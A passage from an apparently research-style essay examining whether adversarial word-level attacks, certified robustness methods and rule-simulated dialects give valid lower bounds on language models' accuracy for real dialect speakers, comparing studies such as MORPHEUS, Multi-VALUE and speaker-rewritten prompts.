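These are direct measurements of the search gap. The gap is about 2 points for synonyms. For typing errors, it is 26 points with ordinary training and 49 points with adversarial training, which had taught the model to resist this attack. HotFlip missed failures such as "you've sern them a million times", which one model classed as positive although it had correctly classed the version with "seen" as negative.

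The size of the variant sets probably explains much of the difference between synonyms and typing errors. No review had more than 5,136 versions with synonyms, but some had as many as 1,436,026 with typing errors. If set size does matter this way, a score from a greedy attack is most trustworthy when the set is small, but a tester could then check every version instead.

Checking every combination of word endings is realistic for short questions. The question about the suspended team in the MORPHEUS paper has 1,024 versions, so checking a thousand questions like it would take about a million runs of the model. A thousand sentences with eight changeable words would take 390 million. The check can stop at the first failure, so most of the runs are for questions that the model gets right in every version.

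Mixed-language text is usually out of reach. A sentence with ten replaceable phrases and fifteen languages has more than 570 billion versions.

### Interval bounds

*Interval bound propagation* covers all the variants at once. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the method finds the lowest and highest values that any permitted form of the word can give it. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on each result inside the network, layer by layer. If the correct answer still scores highest in the worst case these bounds allow, no variant can change the model's answer.

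Suppose a layer calculates $z = b + \sum_j a_j x_j$, and each input $x_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$. The result is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their minimum and inputs with negative weights are at their maximum:

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j \ell_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j u_j$$

Swapping $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ gives the maximum. We can then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each end of the interval.

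Suppose a tiny network represents each form of a verb by two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It calculates $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and answers correctly if the margin $m = h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$ is positive.

| Form | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| wants | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| wanted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
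| Interval | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.6 |

The lowest possible margin is $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, which is above zero, so the network answers correctly for all three forms.

The true minimum is 0.8, so the bound is loose. It combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, and no form of the verb has both. Worst-case circuit analysis can be loose for the same reason when it treats correlated parts as independent. If the network subtracted all of $h_2$ instead of half, the lowest margin would be $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ and the certificate would fail, even though all three forms would still have margins of at least 0.4.

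Eight changeable words would give eight pairs of intervals, and the calculation would still take about as long as running the model twice.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used interval bounds on long film reviews, in which an attacker could replace many of the words with similar ones. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions. They report the attacked accuracy, as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, next to the *certified accuracy*, the share of reviews that the model provably gets right in every version. For one type of network the results were:

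| Training | Under attack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With randomly altered copies | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| To keep interval bounds tight | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The third model's worst-case accuracy on these reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%, a range narrow enough to treat as exact. The second model's could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Tan and colleagues' retraining for MORPHEUS also used altered copies, so interval bounds might well be just as loose for their models.

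The certificates took 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the attack took over three hours. But the certificates are useful only for a model trained to have tight bounds, and that training reduced accuracy on the original reviews from 89% to 81%. Huang and colleagues' version of this training lowered their typing-error model's accuracy on the original text by about 6 points. But that model got 73.1% right when every variant was checked, compared with 25.8% for the adversarially trained model. Under the HotFlip attack, the adversarially trained model had scored slightly higher, 74.9% to 73.1%.

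Network size also limits the method. Huang and colleagues tested only networks with a few layers, because each layer can make the bounds looser. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals become too wide to certify anything after passing through BERT, which is itself very small by current standards.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* works with models of any size because it uses only their answers. It makes many randomly changed copies of each input, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

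In a simple version for text, each copy keeps $s$ of the sentence's $n$ words, chosen at random, and blanks out the rest. Suppose someone replaces $d$ words of the sentence. Whenever all $d$ of them are blanked out, the model sees exactly what it would have seen before, so its vote can't change. An answer's share of the votes can therefore change by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

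If there are two possible answers, the correct one is certain to win as long as its share $p$ satisfies $p - \Delta > 1/2$.

If each copy keeps four words of a 20-word sentence, $\Delta$ is 0.20 for one replaced word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. If 95% of the votes are correct, the correct answer is safe against any two replacements ($0.95 - 0.37 = 0.58$) but not against three ($0.44$). If each copy kept ten words, a single replacement would give $\Delta = 0.5$, and even a unanimous vote could not guarantee the answer. The model therefore has to work from a small part of the sentence.

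*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes the model's task easier by filling the gaps with synonyms, then discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted. It multiplies $\Delta$ by a factor between 0 and 1 for how reliably the synonyms restore the meaning. A smaller factor makes the certificate stronger, but the certificate is valid only if the factor is that small. *CluCERT* also uses a language model to cut the input down to its most informative words before certifying the shortened version. A change to the user's own wording could affect which words the language model keeps, and the certificate doesn't obviously cover that.

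A tester usually can't run every possible copy, so the certificate rests on a sample and holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also applies only to the voting system, so a company that wanted to rely on it would have to run its model many times for every question. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) find in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that the number of samples can be cut to a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number with little loss.

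Smoothing can also reduce accuracy on unaltered text. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that one method, SAFER, had to drop from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of long film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions, so a certified bound can be high enough to be useful on an easy task.

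### How far the certificates reach

Most of these methods allow only replacements, but people who write in a dialect also leave words out, add them and change their order. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify small classifiers against inserted and deleted characters as well as replaced ones. On a news-classification task, they could certify 38.80% of examples against one edit and 13.93% against two. Dropping the "s" from "wants" takes one edit, but dropping "does" from "Where does she live?" takes five, counting the space.

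Certificates for large language models are similarly limited. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a safety filter built on GPT-4o, now an old model, against an average of about two replaced tokens. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens certificates for prompts with random changes that preserve the meaning. Its methods address typical variation more than the worst case, and it leaves tighter certificates and long answers to future work.

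A developer who has a certified accuracy $C$ can use it in place of $A - g$ in the earlier formula, which becomes $R \ge C - u - t - l$. This removes the search gap but often makes the uncovered share $u$ larger, because the variant sets have to be simple enough to certify. Jia and colleagues' best model has a certified accuracy of 74.2%. If 60% of the reviews people wrote contained a dropped word or some other change that the certificate doesn't cover, the model's guaranteed accuracy would be at most 14.2%.

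## Variants that change the meaning or that nobody would write

Even an exhaustive search gives a misleading score if the tester marks the responses wrongly. Testers mark each response against the original question's answer, which is fair only if the rewording hasn't changed that answer. Nobody can check this by hand for every variant an attack tries, so testers rely on the rules that generate the variants to keep the answer the same.

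### When a word ending changes the answer

Suppose a passage reads "Lim ran the chess club until 2019. Devi has run it since." The correct answer to "Who runs the chess club?" is Devi. Changing "runs" to "run" leaves the answer the same, but changing it to "ran" makes the answer Lim. MORPHEUS, the attack on word endings, could make either change, and a tester would still mark only "Devi" as correct. Two invented models show what can happen:

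| Model | "Who runs…" | "Who run…" | "Who ran…" | Score in the test | Score with correct marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands tense | Devi | Devi | Lim | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores verb endings | Devi | Devi | Devi | 1 | 0 |

So a changed answer can make the score too low or too high. Trying to make a model robust could also cause the error. The simplest of Tan and colleagues' encodings reduces each word to its base form, which makes all three questions identical, so no model that uses the encoding could tell them apart.

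*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from attacks on a version of BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" reversed BERT's classification, although the reviewer's advice is the same. Another attack changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's classification switched from negative to positive. The new classification is arguably right for the new wording, but the attack still counted as a success.

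In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) discuss an even clearer case. An attack meant to make a translation model output the German for "dog sits" turned a sentence about a toddler cooking into one about a dog sitting, which the model translated correctly. They argue that even replacing words only with synonyms doesn't guarantee the same answer, because a small change to a borderline review can change its correct label. They propose measuring how much the output changes relative to the change in the input. This measure doesn't assume that the correct answer stays the same, but it isn't an accuracy, so it can't be a lower bound on one.

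Rewriting a sentence in another dialect can also change the correct answer. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite standard English as African American English. One of the rules changed "I am at the office" to "I be at the office". In African American English, this "be" means that the speaker is habitually at the office, and they may be somewhere else now. If a tester kept "at the office" as the answer to "Where is the speaker now?", a model would be marked correct for misunderstanding the sentence.

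### Implausible variants and the size of the set

A variant nobody would write is less of a problem because it can only make the bound too low, even if its correct answer has changed. A changed answer can make the bound false only if people actually write the variant and the model still gives the old answer.

The ranking claim, however, can fail because of variants that nobody would write. Suppose one model fails only on sentences nobody writes, and another fails less often under attack but on sentences people write every day. The attack would rank the second model higher, although the first handles everyday sentences better.

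Plausibility also affects how large the variant sets should be. Suppose a model gets 78% of dialect speakers' questions right, though its developer doesn't know this. The developer searches three variant sets exhaustively, each containing the one above it in the table. None of the variants changes the correct answer, and the users ask the same questions that are in the test set.

| Variants allowed | Real inputs covered | Worst-case accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
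|---|---|---|---|
| Added or dropped "-s" | 55% | 84% | 39% |
| Also dropped words such as "is" and "does" | 90% | 71% | 61% |
| Also any change of word order | 98% | 22% | 20% |

The guaranteed accuracy is the worst-case accuracy minus the share of inputs the set leaves out. A developer who used the smallest set and ignored coverage would report a lower bound of 84%, which is 6 points above the real accuracy. The largest set gives 22%, which is valid but too low to be useful. The middle set gives 71%, which is valid and informative, but the developer can't tell this from the scores and might well prefer the 84%.

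Nobody would use most of the word orders in the largest set. Removing them would raise the worst-case accuracy without reducing coverage, as long as the developer could tell them apart from the unusual orders that people do use. Pruning can change the score substantially, as PolyGloss's translation filter did.

### Human checks of text attacks

Researchers who design attacks often include a small human check. In a typical example, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to find synonyms that cause misclassification, and reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

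Morris and colleagues re-examined this attack along with TextFooler. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten crowdworkers rate whether the changes in each one preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.70 for the genetic attack and 3.28 for TextFooler, both below the 4 that means "agree". A grammar checker found that 38% of the altered texts contained new errors.

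The wording of the question may explain part of the difference from earlier studies. According to Morris and colleagues, people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

They then made a stricter version of TextFooler, which required the swapped words, and the whole sentences, to match more closely in meaning, as measured automatically. It also rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. Average ratings rose to about 4, but the attack seldom succeeded. The table gives the attack's success rate against BERT, including for versions with one of the stricter checks removed.

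| Version of the attack | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 93.2 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| All stricter checks | 5.3 | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| No grammar check | 5.8 | 11.6 | 15.4 |
| No sentence check | 22.9 | 28.7 | 44.4 |
| No word check | 74.6 | 52.9 | 82.7 |

On Yelp reviews, BERT kept about 7% of its accuracy under the original attack and about 95% under the strict one. A developer could have reported either figure as a lower bound on generalisation.

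The stricter checks probably removed some valid variants as well. In one review, they ruled out changing "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", which seems to turn praise into criticism. But they also ruled out changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly alters the reviewer's opinion. If people write the sentences that such checks exclude, the higher score may not be a valid lower bound.

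A larger study asked directly whether the answer had changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks, over 3,000 texts in all. Each person labelled ten texts as positive or negative, without seeing another version of the same text, and said whether a computer had altered them. The results for some of the attacks were:

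| Texts | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |

The 17-point difference between the first two rows is a rough estimate of how often the attacks changed or obscured the answer. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an earlier evaluation of text attacks, also concluded that most attacks fool the model but often produce unnatural language and fail to preserve the label.

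Variants that change the correct answer aren't always worded unnaturally. People did little better than guessing on the texts from BAE and CLARE, but found them less suspicious than TextFooler's. BAE and CLARE use a language model to choose replacement words that fit the sentence, but a word can fit and still reverse the meaning, as when "dull" replaces "brilliant" in a film review.

TextFooler's label score is close to that of the original reviews, even though Morris and colleagues' raters were unsure that its changes preserved the meaning. Both results can be true, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be obviously negative. The bound requires only that the correct answer stay the same, so ratings of meaning can make an attack look worse than it is. By either measure, changing word endings is probably safer than replacing words, though native speakers doubted that every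 question MORPHEUS altered had kept its meaning.

Limiting the number of changed words doesn't solve the problem, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people were more suspicious of texts with more changes, but no worse at labelling them.

### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report widely varying rates at which automatically generated variants preserve the task. For *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, two members of the research team compared 360 prompts, rewritten to imitate English learners with eight first languages, with the originals. A third member settled disagreements. Depending on the first language, between 60.0% and 73.3% of the prompts kept both their meaning and the information needed for the task.

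GPT-5.2's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 96.8% to 71.7% when the problems were rewritten to imitate Arabic speakers. Some of the rewritten problems may have become impossible to answer, so the drop may overstate the model's weakness.

The 360 prompts came from only 45 originals. In a separate check of 12 originals, 91.7% of the prompts survived even after the researchers added mild typing errors to the learner-style rewriting. The typing errors can hardly have made the prompts clearer, so the estimates probably depend heavily on which prompts the researchers chose.

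Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report a far higher share of valid variants for simpler changes, such as typing errors and deleted short words. They counted a variant as valid if the original answer was still correct and the question still contained the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions by this standard and found 99.8% valid, with five failures. Failures occurred when a change damaged a crucial phrase such as "greater than".

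The true rate may be lower. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of it. If GPT-5 flagged as few cases there as it did overall, the experts must have flagged about 6%.

Other checks fall between these extremes, but they measure different things. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five people checked about 1,250 paraphrases that several model judges had already unanimously approved, and agreed in over 92% of cases that the meaning was the same. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators gave model-written prompts an average score of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task.

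*AgentRobustBench* (2026) used gpt-5.4 instead of human raters for its check. The model compared 50 pairs for each type of change and found no shifts in intent. This is weaker evidence than human ratings, because a judge model would approve a variant that it misread in the same way as the tested model.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) told a language model to replace words in SQuAD passages with synonyms but to leave the words of the answer unchanged. This keeps the answer in the passage, though a change elsewhere could still make it wrong.

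It is harder to check automatically whether people would write a sentence. Chataigner and colleagues had three raters judge whether 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded realistic. Only about a third of the attempts to switch between active and passive voice met the criteria, mainly because the models also made changes they weren't supposed to make. Most of the raters' disagreements were about realism, and none of them had formal expertise in African American English.

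Chataigner and colleagues also tried an automatic filter that rejected a paraphrase if it was much less predictable to a language model than the original. For African American English, the filter made the selection agree less with the human judgements, possibly because the language model was biased against the dialect. Morris and colleagues' grammar checker would cause a similar problem, since one of its rules flags "they does". In a dialect test, such filters can remove the sentences the developer wants to include, which reduces coverage and can make the reported bound false.

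How plausible a variant must be depends on the purpose of the test, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out. A phishing email that looks odd may not fool anyone, but a user who types an odd-looking question still needs an answer.

### More natural adversarial examples

Some researchers have tried to generate natural examples from the start instead of filtering out unnatural ones. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) complained that altered inputs are "often unnatural". They searched a generative model's internal representations for adversarial examples rather than editing the words directly.

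In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) identified the words that most influenced a classifier's decisions, then gave some of those words to the language model GPT-2 along with the opposite label, and had it write a new text. One version found the influential words from the classifier's outputs alone, and the other used its gradients. Three people judged each of 150 examples per method. The table gives the percentages that they found natural and that fooled the original classifier.

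| Method | Hate speech: natural | Hate speech: fooled | Inference: natural | Inference: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53 | 69 | 57 | 57 |
| HotFlip | 27 | 30 | 64 | 33 |
| New method, outputs only | 67 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| New method, gradients | 73 | 21 | 89 | 27 |

The new method's examples were more natural than TextFooler's but succeeded much less often. Unnatural wording doesn't always make an attack stronger, though, because HotFlip's hate-speech examples were much less natural than those from the outputs-only version and no more effective. The lower success rates don't show that models rarely fail on natural text, because GPT-2 wrote the texts without searching for the ones that would most harm the models' performance.

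The bigger problem for the claim of a lower bound is that the new texts are not versions of existing test questions, so people had to label each one, and there is no set of variants over which to take a minimum. The examples can reveal faults in a classifier, but its accuracy on them is not a lower bound.

### What implausible failures are good for

Someone defending these attacks could reply that a failure on an implausible input can still reveal a real weakness. Hardly anyone would write "Foxes News", but a translation model that mistranslates it may well mishandle other unfamiliar names.

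This is a good argument for using attacks to find and fix faults. It also partly supports the ranking claim, since if two models are otherwise equal, the one without the weakness should do better on real text. It doesn't support the bound claim, because we can find a weakness without learning how often users will run into it.

Training models on such examples has had small and mixed effects. Gabriel and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier further on 150 examples from each method and tested it on HateCheck, a set of cases based on practical concerns about such systems. Its F1 score rose from 55.01 to 55.92 with HotFlip's examples, few of which people had found natural, and to 56.69 with the most natural ones. BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell slightly when Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to its training data, and rose slightly when they added 825 examples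 from the stricter attack.

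## Simulated dialects and text by real speakers

The lower-bound argument holds only if the simulated variants include what people write and if people ask the questions in the test set. Several studies have compared simulated dialect with text by real speakers, and their results differ on which is harder for models.

### Rules for 50 dialects

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program of the same name that rewrites standard American English in 50 dialects. Its rules cover 189 of the 235 grammatical features that 87 linguists documented in eWAVE, an atlas of varieties of English.

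One rule replaces "there" with "it" where "there" only indicates that something exists, so "There is a man here who speaks English" becomes "It is a man here who speaks English." Another removes the ending from the verb, which then gives "It is a man here who speak English."

The atlas rates how common each feature is in each dialect, and Multi-VALUE converts the ratings into probabilities. It always applies a rule for an obligatory feature, applies one for a rare feature 30% of the time, and uses 60% for those in between. If a dialect had a probability of 60% for "it" and 30% for the bare verb, the program would produce these versions:

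| Version | Probability |
|---|---|
| There is a man here who speaks English | 28% |
| It is a man here who speaks English | 42% |
| There is a man here who speak English | 12% |
| It is a man here who speak English | 18% |

A model that fails only on the last version has an 82% chance of passing, because the test uses one random draw. Ziems and colleagues say their tests help to understand "worst-case performances", but the program generates variants without using any information about the model being tested, so it measures accuracy on random variants.

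Seventy-two people marked faulty changes in 19,000 sentence pairs. Of the 92 rules with enough judgements, 55 had no errors by majority vote, and the least accurate was right 82% of the time. This is good evidence that speakers accept most of what the rules produce but, like the ratings of MORPHEUS's output, it can't show what is missing from the generated text.

The simulated dialects lowered the scores of the models tested, all of which are now old. The table gives F1 for question answering on CoQA (conversations about a passage), the share of database queries that returned the right result on Spider, and BLEU for translation from English to German.

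| Dialect | RoBERTa, CoQA | T5-3b, Spider | NLLB 1.3B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | 75.6 | 42.6 |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 73.4 | 40.6 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| African American | 76.6 | 66.9 | 34.2 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 66.5 | 29.4 |
| Singapore | 68.8 | 64.9 | 25.3 |

### Questions that speakers corrected

Ziems and colleagues also made versions of CoQA with speakers of Chicano and Indian English. Models scored slightly lower on the simulated questions than on the speakers' versions in every case:

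| Model | Chicano, simulated | Chicano, speakers | Indian, simulated | Indian, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.6 | 76.7 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| RoBERTa | 81.5 | 81.6 | 76.1 | 77.7 |

They conclude that "Synthetic results are a lower bound on performance for a target dialect". This applies the lower-bound claim to random variants instead of adversarial ones. They reason that the rules may put more dialect features into a question than some speakers would. *DialectLLM* (2026) also criticises rule-based methods because they "often produce exaggerated feature applications".

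The comparison is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the speakers only checked the program's questions and either rephrased or removed the changes they found ungrammatical. They accepted 82.7% of the altered Chicano English questions and 66.1% of the Indian English ones. A word or construction that the rules can't produce could enter the speakers' version only when a speaker rephrased a faulty question, so the two versions were bound to be similar.

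The results also support the ranking claim, though with the same weakness. On the speakers' Indian English questions, RoBERTa scored 77.7 with standard training, 79.7 after training on a mixture of simulated dialects and 80.5 after training on simulated Indian English. The three versions ranked in the same order on the simulated questions.

*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) suggests how misleading this kind of overlap can be. Han trained a language model to write Korean regional dialects, using text altered by rules. One measure of success counted the words in the model's output that were on a list of known dialect words, all of which the rules could produce. To test the effect of this overlap, Han set aside a fifth of these words and counted only those. Simulated training data gave 91.8% of the improvement that real dialect data gave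 when the rules could produce the words set aside, but only 8.1% when Han withheld them from the rules. Measures that didn't use the list hardly changed.

### Six dialects and three models

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions from three benchmarks into six dialects. BoolQ has yes/no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ has science exam questions, and MMLU has questions on 57 subjects. They tested three models, all now old. Singapore English usually lowered scores the most. On BoolQ, it lowered them by 4.8 points for Gemma 2B, 5.6 for Mistral 7B and 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini. On SciQ, the drops were 2.6, 1.9 and 1.6 points.

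Pan and colleagues focus on the questions each model had answered correctly in standard English. For those questions, MMLU accuracy in Singapore English fell by 21.6, 10.1 and 11.2 points. Each model starts at 100% on this subset, so its score can only fall. The table compares these losses with the results for all the altered questions. Its last column, which is not in the paper, is the original accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

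| Model | Original wording | Singapore version | Correct answers lost | Right on both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.1% | 21.6% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 58.5% | 10.1% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 68.7% | 11.2% | 63.5% |

In simulated Singapore English, Gemma gave wrong answers to a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, but it correctly answered just as many that it had previously got wrong, so its score did not change. That score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of the changes are probably luck.

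The last column shows worst-case accuracy over just two variants. GPT-4o-mini scores 5 points lower on this measure than on the Singapore version alone, although nobody searched for wordings that would lower its accuracy.

In the American dialects, the three especially harmful rules ("it" for "there", "y'all", and leaving out "is" or "are") each account for 64% to 85% of the loss on the questions where they apply. Leaving out "the" rarely did any harm. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" to "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", but switched to "yes" when "is there" became "is it". Its answer also changed when a question about whether you can drive with a beer in Texas used "y'all".

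Some of the rules interact. When Pan and colleagues applied three of the most harmful Singapore English rules together, the loss was not the sum of the separate losses. An attack that tries one rule at a time could therefore miss the worst combination.

### Prompts rewritten by speakers

Ziems and colleagues expect simulated dialect to be harder for models than real dialect. Pan and colleagues suspect the opposite and warn that their own results may understate the problem, because Lin, Mao and colleagues found larger losses on African American English written by people than on Multi-VALUE's simulation of it (*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, 2024).

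Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers to rewrite 1,216 prompts from seven benchmarks of programming, logic, maths and planning. The opening of one maths problem, "John is raising money for a school trip", became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip". The writers had to keep all the numbers, names and conditions, but could add filler words. Other speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who didn't speak the dialect checked that no essential information was lost.

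The models' average success rate fell from 59.7% on the standard prompts to 52.9% on the rewritten ones. For five of the models, Lin and colleagues also used Multi-VALUE's rules to add African American English features to the standard prompts, at five densities from none to the maximum. The losses generally grew with density, but even the largest were usually much smaller than those from the speakers' text.

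| Model | Standard English | Written by speakers | Largest loss from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | smaller than from speakers' text |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | smaller |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.1% | 46.0% | smaller |
| Phi-3-Medium | 51.3% | 45.4% | smaller |
| Phi-3-Mini | 45.6% | 41.0% | larger |

For four of the five models, scores on simulated dialect were higher than scores on text by real speakers, so the simulated scores were not lower bounds, even with the rules at full strength. This comparison is better evidence than the CoQA one because the writers started from the standard prompts rather than the program's output.

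The study by Lin and colleagues has weaknesses too. About 80% of GPT-4o's drop comes from the planning task, where its success rate fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On the other tasks, it fell only from about 84.4% to 81.5%. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its planning score fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. GPT-o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, lost only 1.7 points on planning and 2.6 overall. Current models also reason before they answer, so the gap between simulated and real dialect may be much smaller for them.

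The prompts also aren't spontaneous. People hired to rewrite a logic puzzle in their dialect may use more dialect than they would when typing their own questions. If so, the losses for real users would be smaller than those in the table.

### The missing experiment

Lin and colleagues' result shows that Multi-VALUE's scores aren't lower bounds, at least for these models and this dialect. It doesn't refute the claim about adversarial attacks, because Multi-VALUE doesn't search for the version of a text that lowers a model's score the most. Even the version with the highest density of dialect features may not be the one that does so.

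A search might well close the gap. GPT-4o's score would have to fall by at least 11.6 points, from 83.2% to 71.6%. On the Singapore English questions, taking the worse of only two wordings lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 8 points. Many of Lin and colleagues' prompts are several sentences long, so a search could choose from hundreds of versions of each.

An experiment that needs no new data would settle this for African American English. For each standard prompt, a tester would list every place where a dialect rule could apply, then search for a combination of changes that makes the model fail. If each prompt had ten such places, checking every version would take about 1.2 million runs of the model, while a search that tries one change at a time would take about 12,000 per pass. The tester would then compare the model's score under attack with its score on the speakers' versions of the same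 prompts.

If the attacked score were clearly higher than the score on the speakers' text for any model, the bound claim would be false for that model. If the search had been complete, the rules would have to be at fault, because the questions are the same. If the attacked score were lower for every model, the claim would have passed its first fair test. With a dozen or more models, the experiment would also test the ranking claim by showing whether the models that withstand the attack best also do best on the speakers' text.

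A favourable result would still not be a proof. The tester should also check how many of the speakers' prompts the rules could have produced, which is probably almost none. Deducting for the missing coverage would then leave no guarantee. The bound would have held because the attack was severe enough to make up for everything the rules leave out, and a tester couldn't assume the same for another dialect.

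### What the rules leave out

Lin and colleagues compared the two sets of prompts to find the words that most distinguished them. Some, such as "gon" and "gotta", are well-known features of the dialect. Others, such as "up", come from phrases like "wrap it up", which some of the writers used where the standard prompts have "encode" the answer. The more of these distinctive words a prompt contained, the more likely GPT-4o was to do worse on it. This correlation was weak (0.32 in size), but stronger than the correlation for a list of 12 well-known dialect words (0.26).

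Simulated and real text also differ in spelling. Multi-VALUE's rules follow the way linguists transcribe interviews, and Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may spell things differently. The speakers who wrote the prompts used "fo'" for "for" and "tryna" for "trying to", and one sample prompt contains the typo "tehn".

The rules also miss differences in how people explain a task. One standard programming prompt asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. In the speaker's version, it begins with "Aight, Listen" and ends with "feel me?", and a comment follows each example. In another case, GPT-4o interpreted the words meant to name a function as a general remark. A program that gives the function the wrong name would fail the test even if its logic were right.

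Multi-VALUE leaves out vocabulary because there are no general rules for it. A Singaporean might write "makan", from Malay, for "eat", or end a sentence with the particle "lah". Dialects also differ in ordinary terms, such as "car park" for "parking lot". *DialectLLM* adds vocabulary and spelling to the grammatical rules and has a language model apply them, which should improve coverage.

Relying on a language model's knowledge of a dialect is riskier. *EnDive* (2025) argues for this approach partly because Multi-VALUE's success rate varies between datasets and dialects. It used GPT-4o to rewrite benchmarks in five dialects, giving the model three examples of each. But in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared model-written interviews and tweets with real ones and found that models often underuse the dialect's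 features. A small Llama model used the habitual "be", as in "He be doing too much", 14% as often as people did.

A survey for *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) had a similar result. In it, 76 dialect speakers rated nine Bavarian answers written by GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 3. The answers averaged 1.1 for how much dialect they contained and 1.4 for authenticity, while a sentence translated by a person got 2.5 and 1.8. That is only one sentence, but its authenticity score isn't much higher than the GPT-4o-mini average, which suggests that even a human translation can sound unnatural to other speakers.

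So rules can exaggerate a dialect, while language models can leave out some of its features. Leaving features out is worse for a lower bound if those features cause failures.

### Evidence from other languages

Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) make the best case for simulation in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*. They invented dialects of seven languages by changing sounds, word endings and whole words, then measured how much worse a multilingual model, now old, translated these dialects into English than the original languages. For real languages and dialects related to those seven, such as Awadhi (close to Hindi) and Moroccan Arabic, they used word lists or parallel text to estimate how much of each kind of change separated each one from its relative among the seven. They could then compare the drop in translation quality for a real language or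 dialect with the drop for an invented dialect at the same distance.

The real losses generally followed the same trends and were often smaller than predicted, which is the direction a lower bound needs. A plausible reason, given by Bafna and colleagues, is that an invented word is completely new to the model, whereas a real dialect word may appear in its training data or resemble a word from another language in that data. An Occitan word, for example, may also be Spanish. This means the simulation was harsh partly because its words were invented. Multi-VALUE's rules invent no words, so this reason to expect smaller real losses doesn't apply to them.

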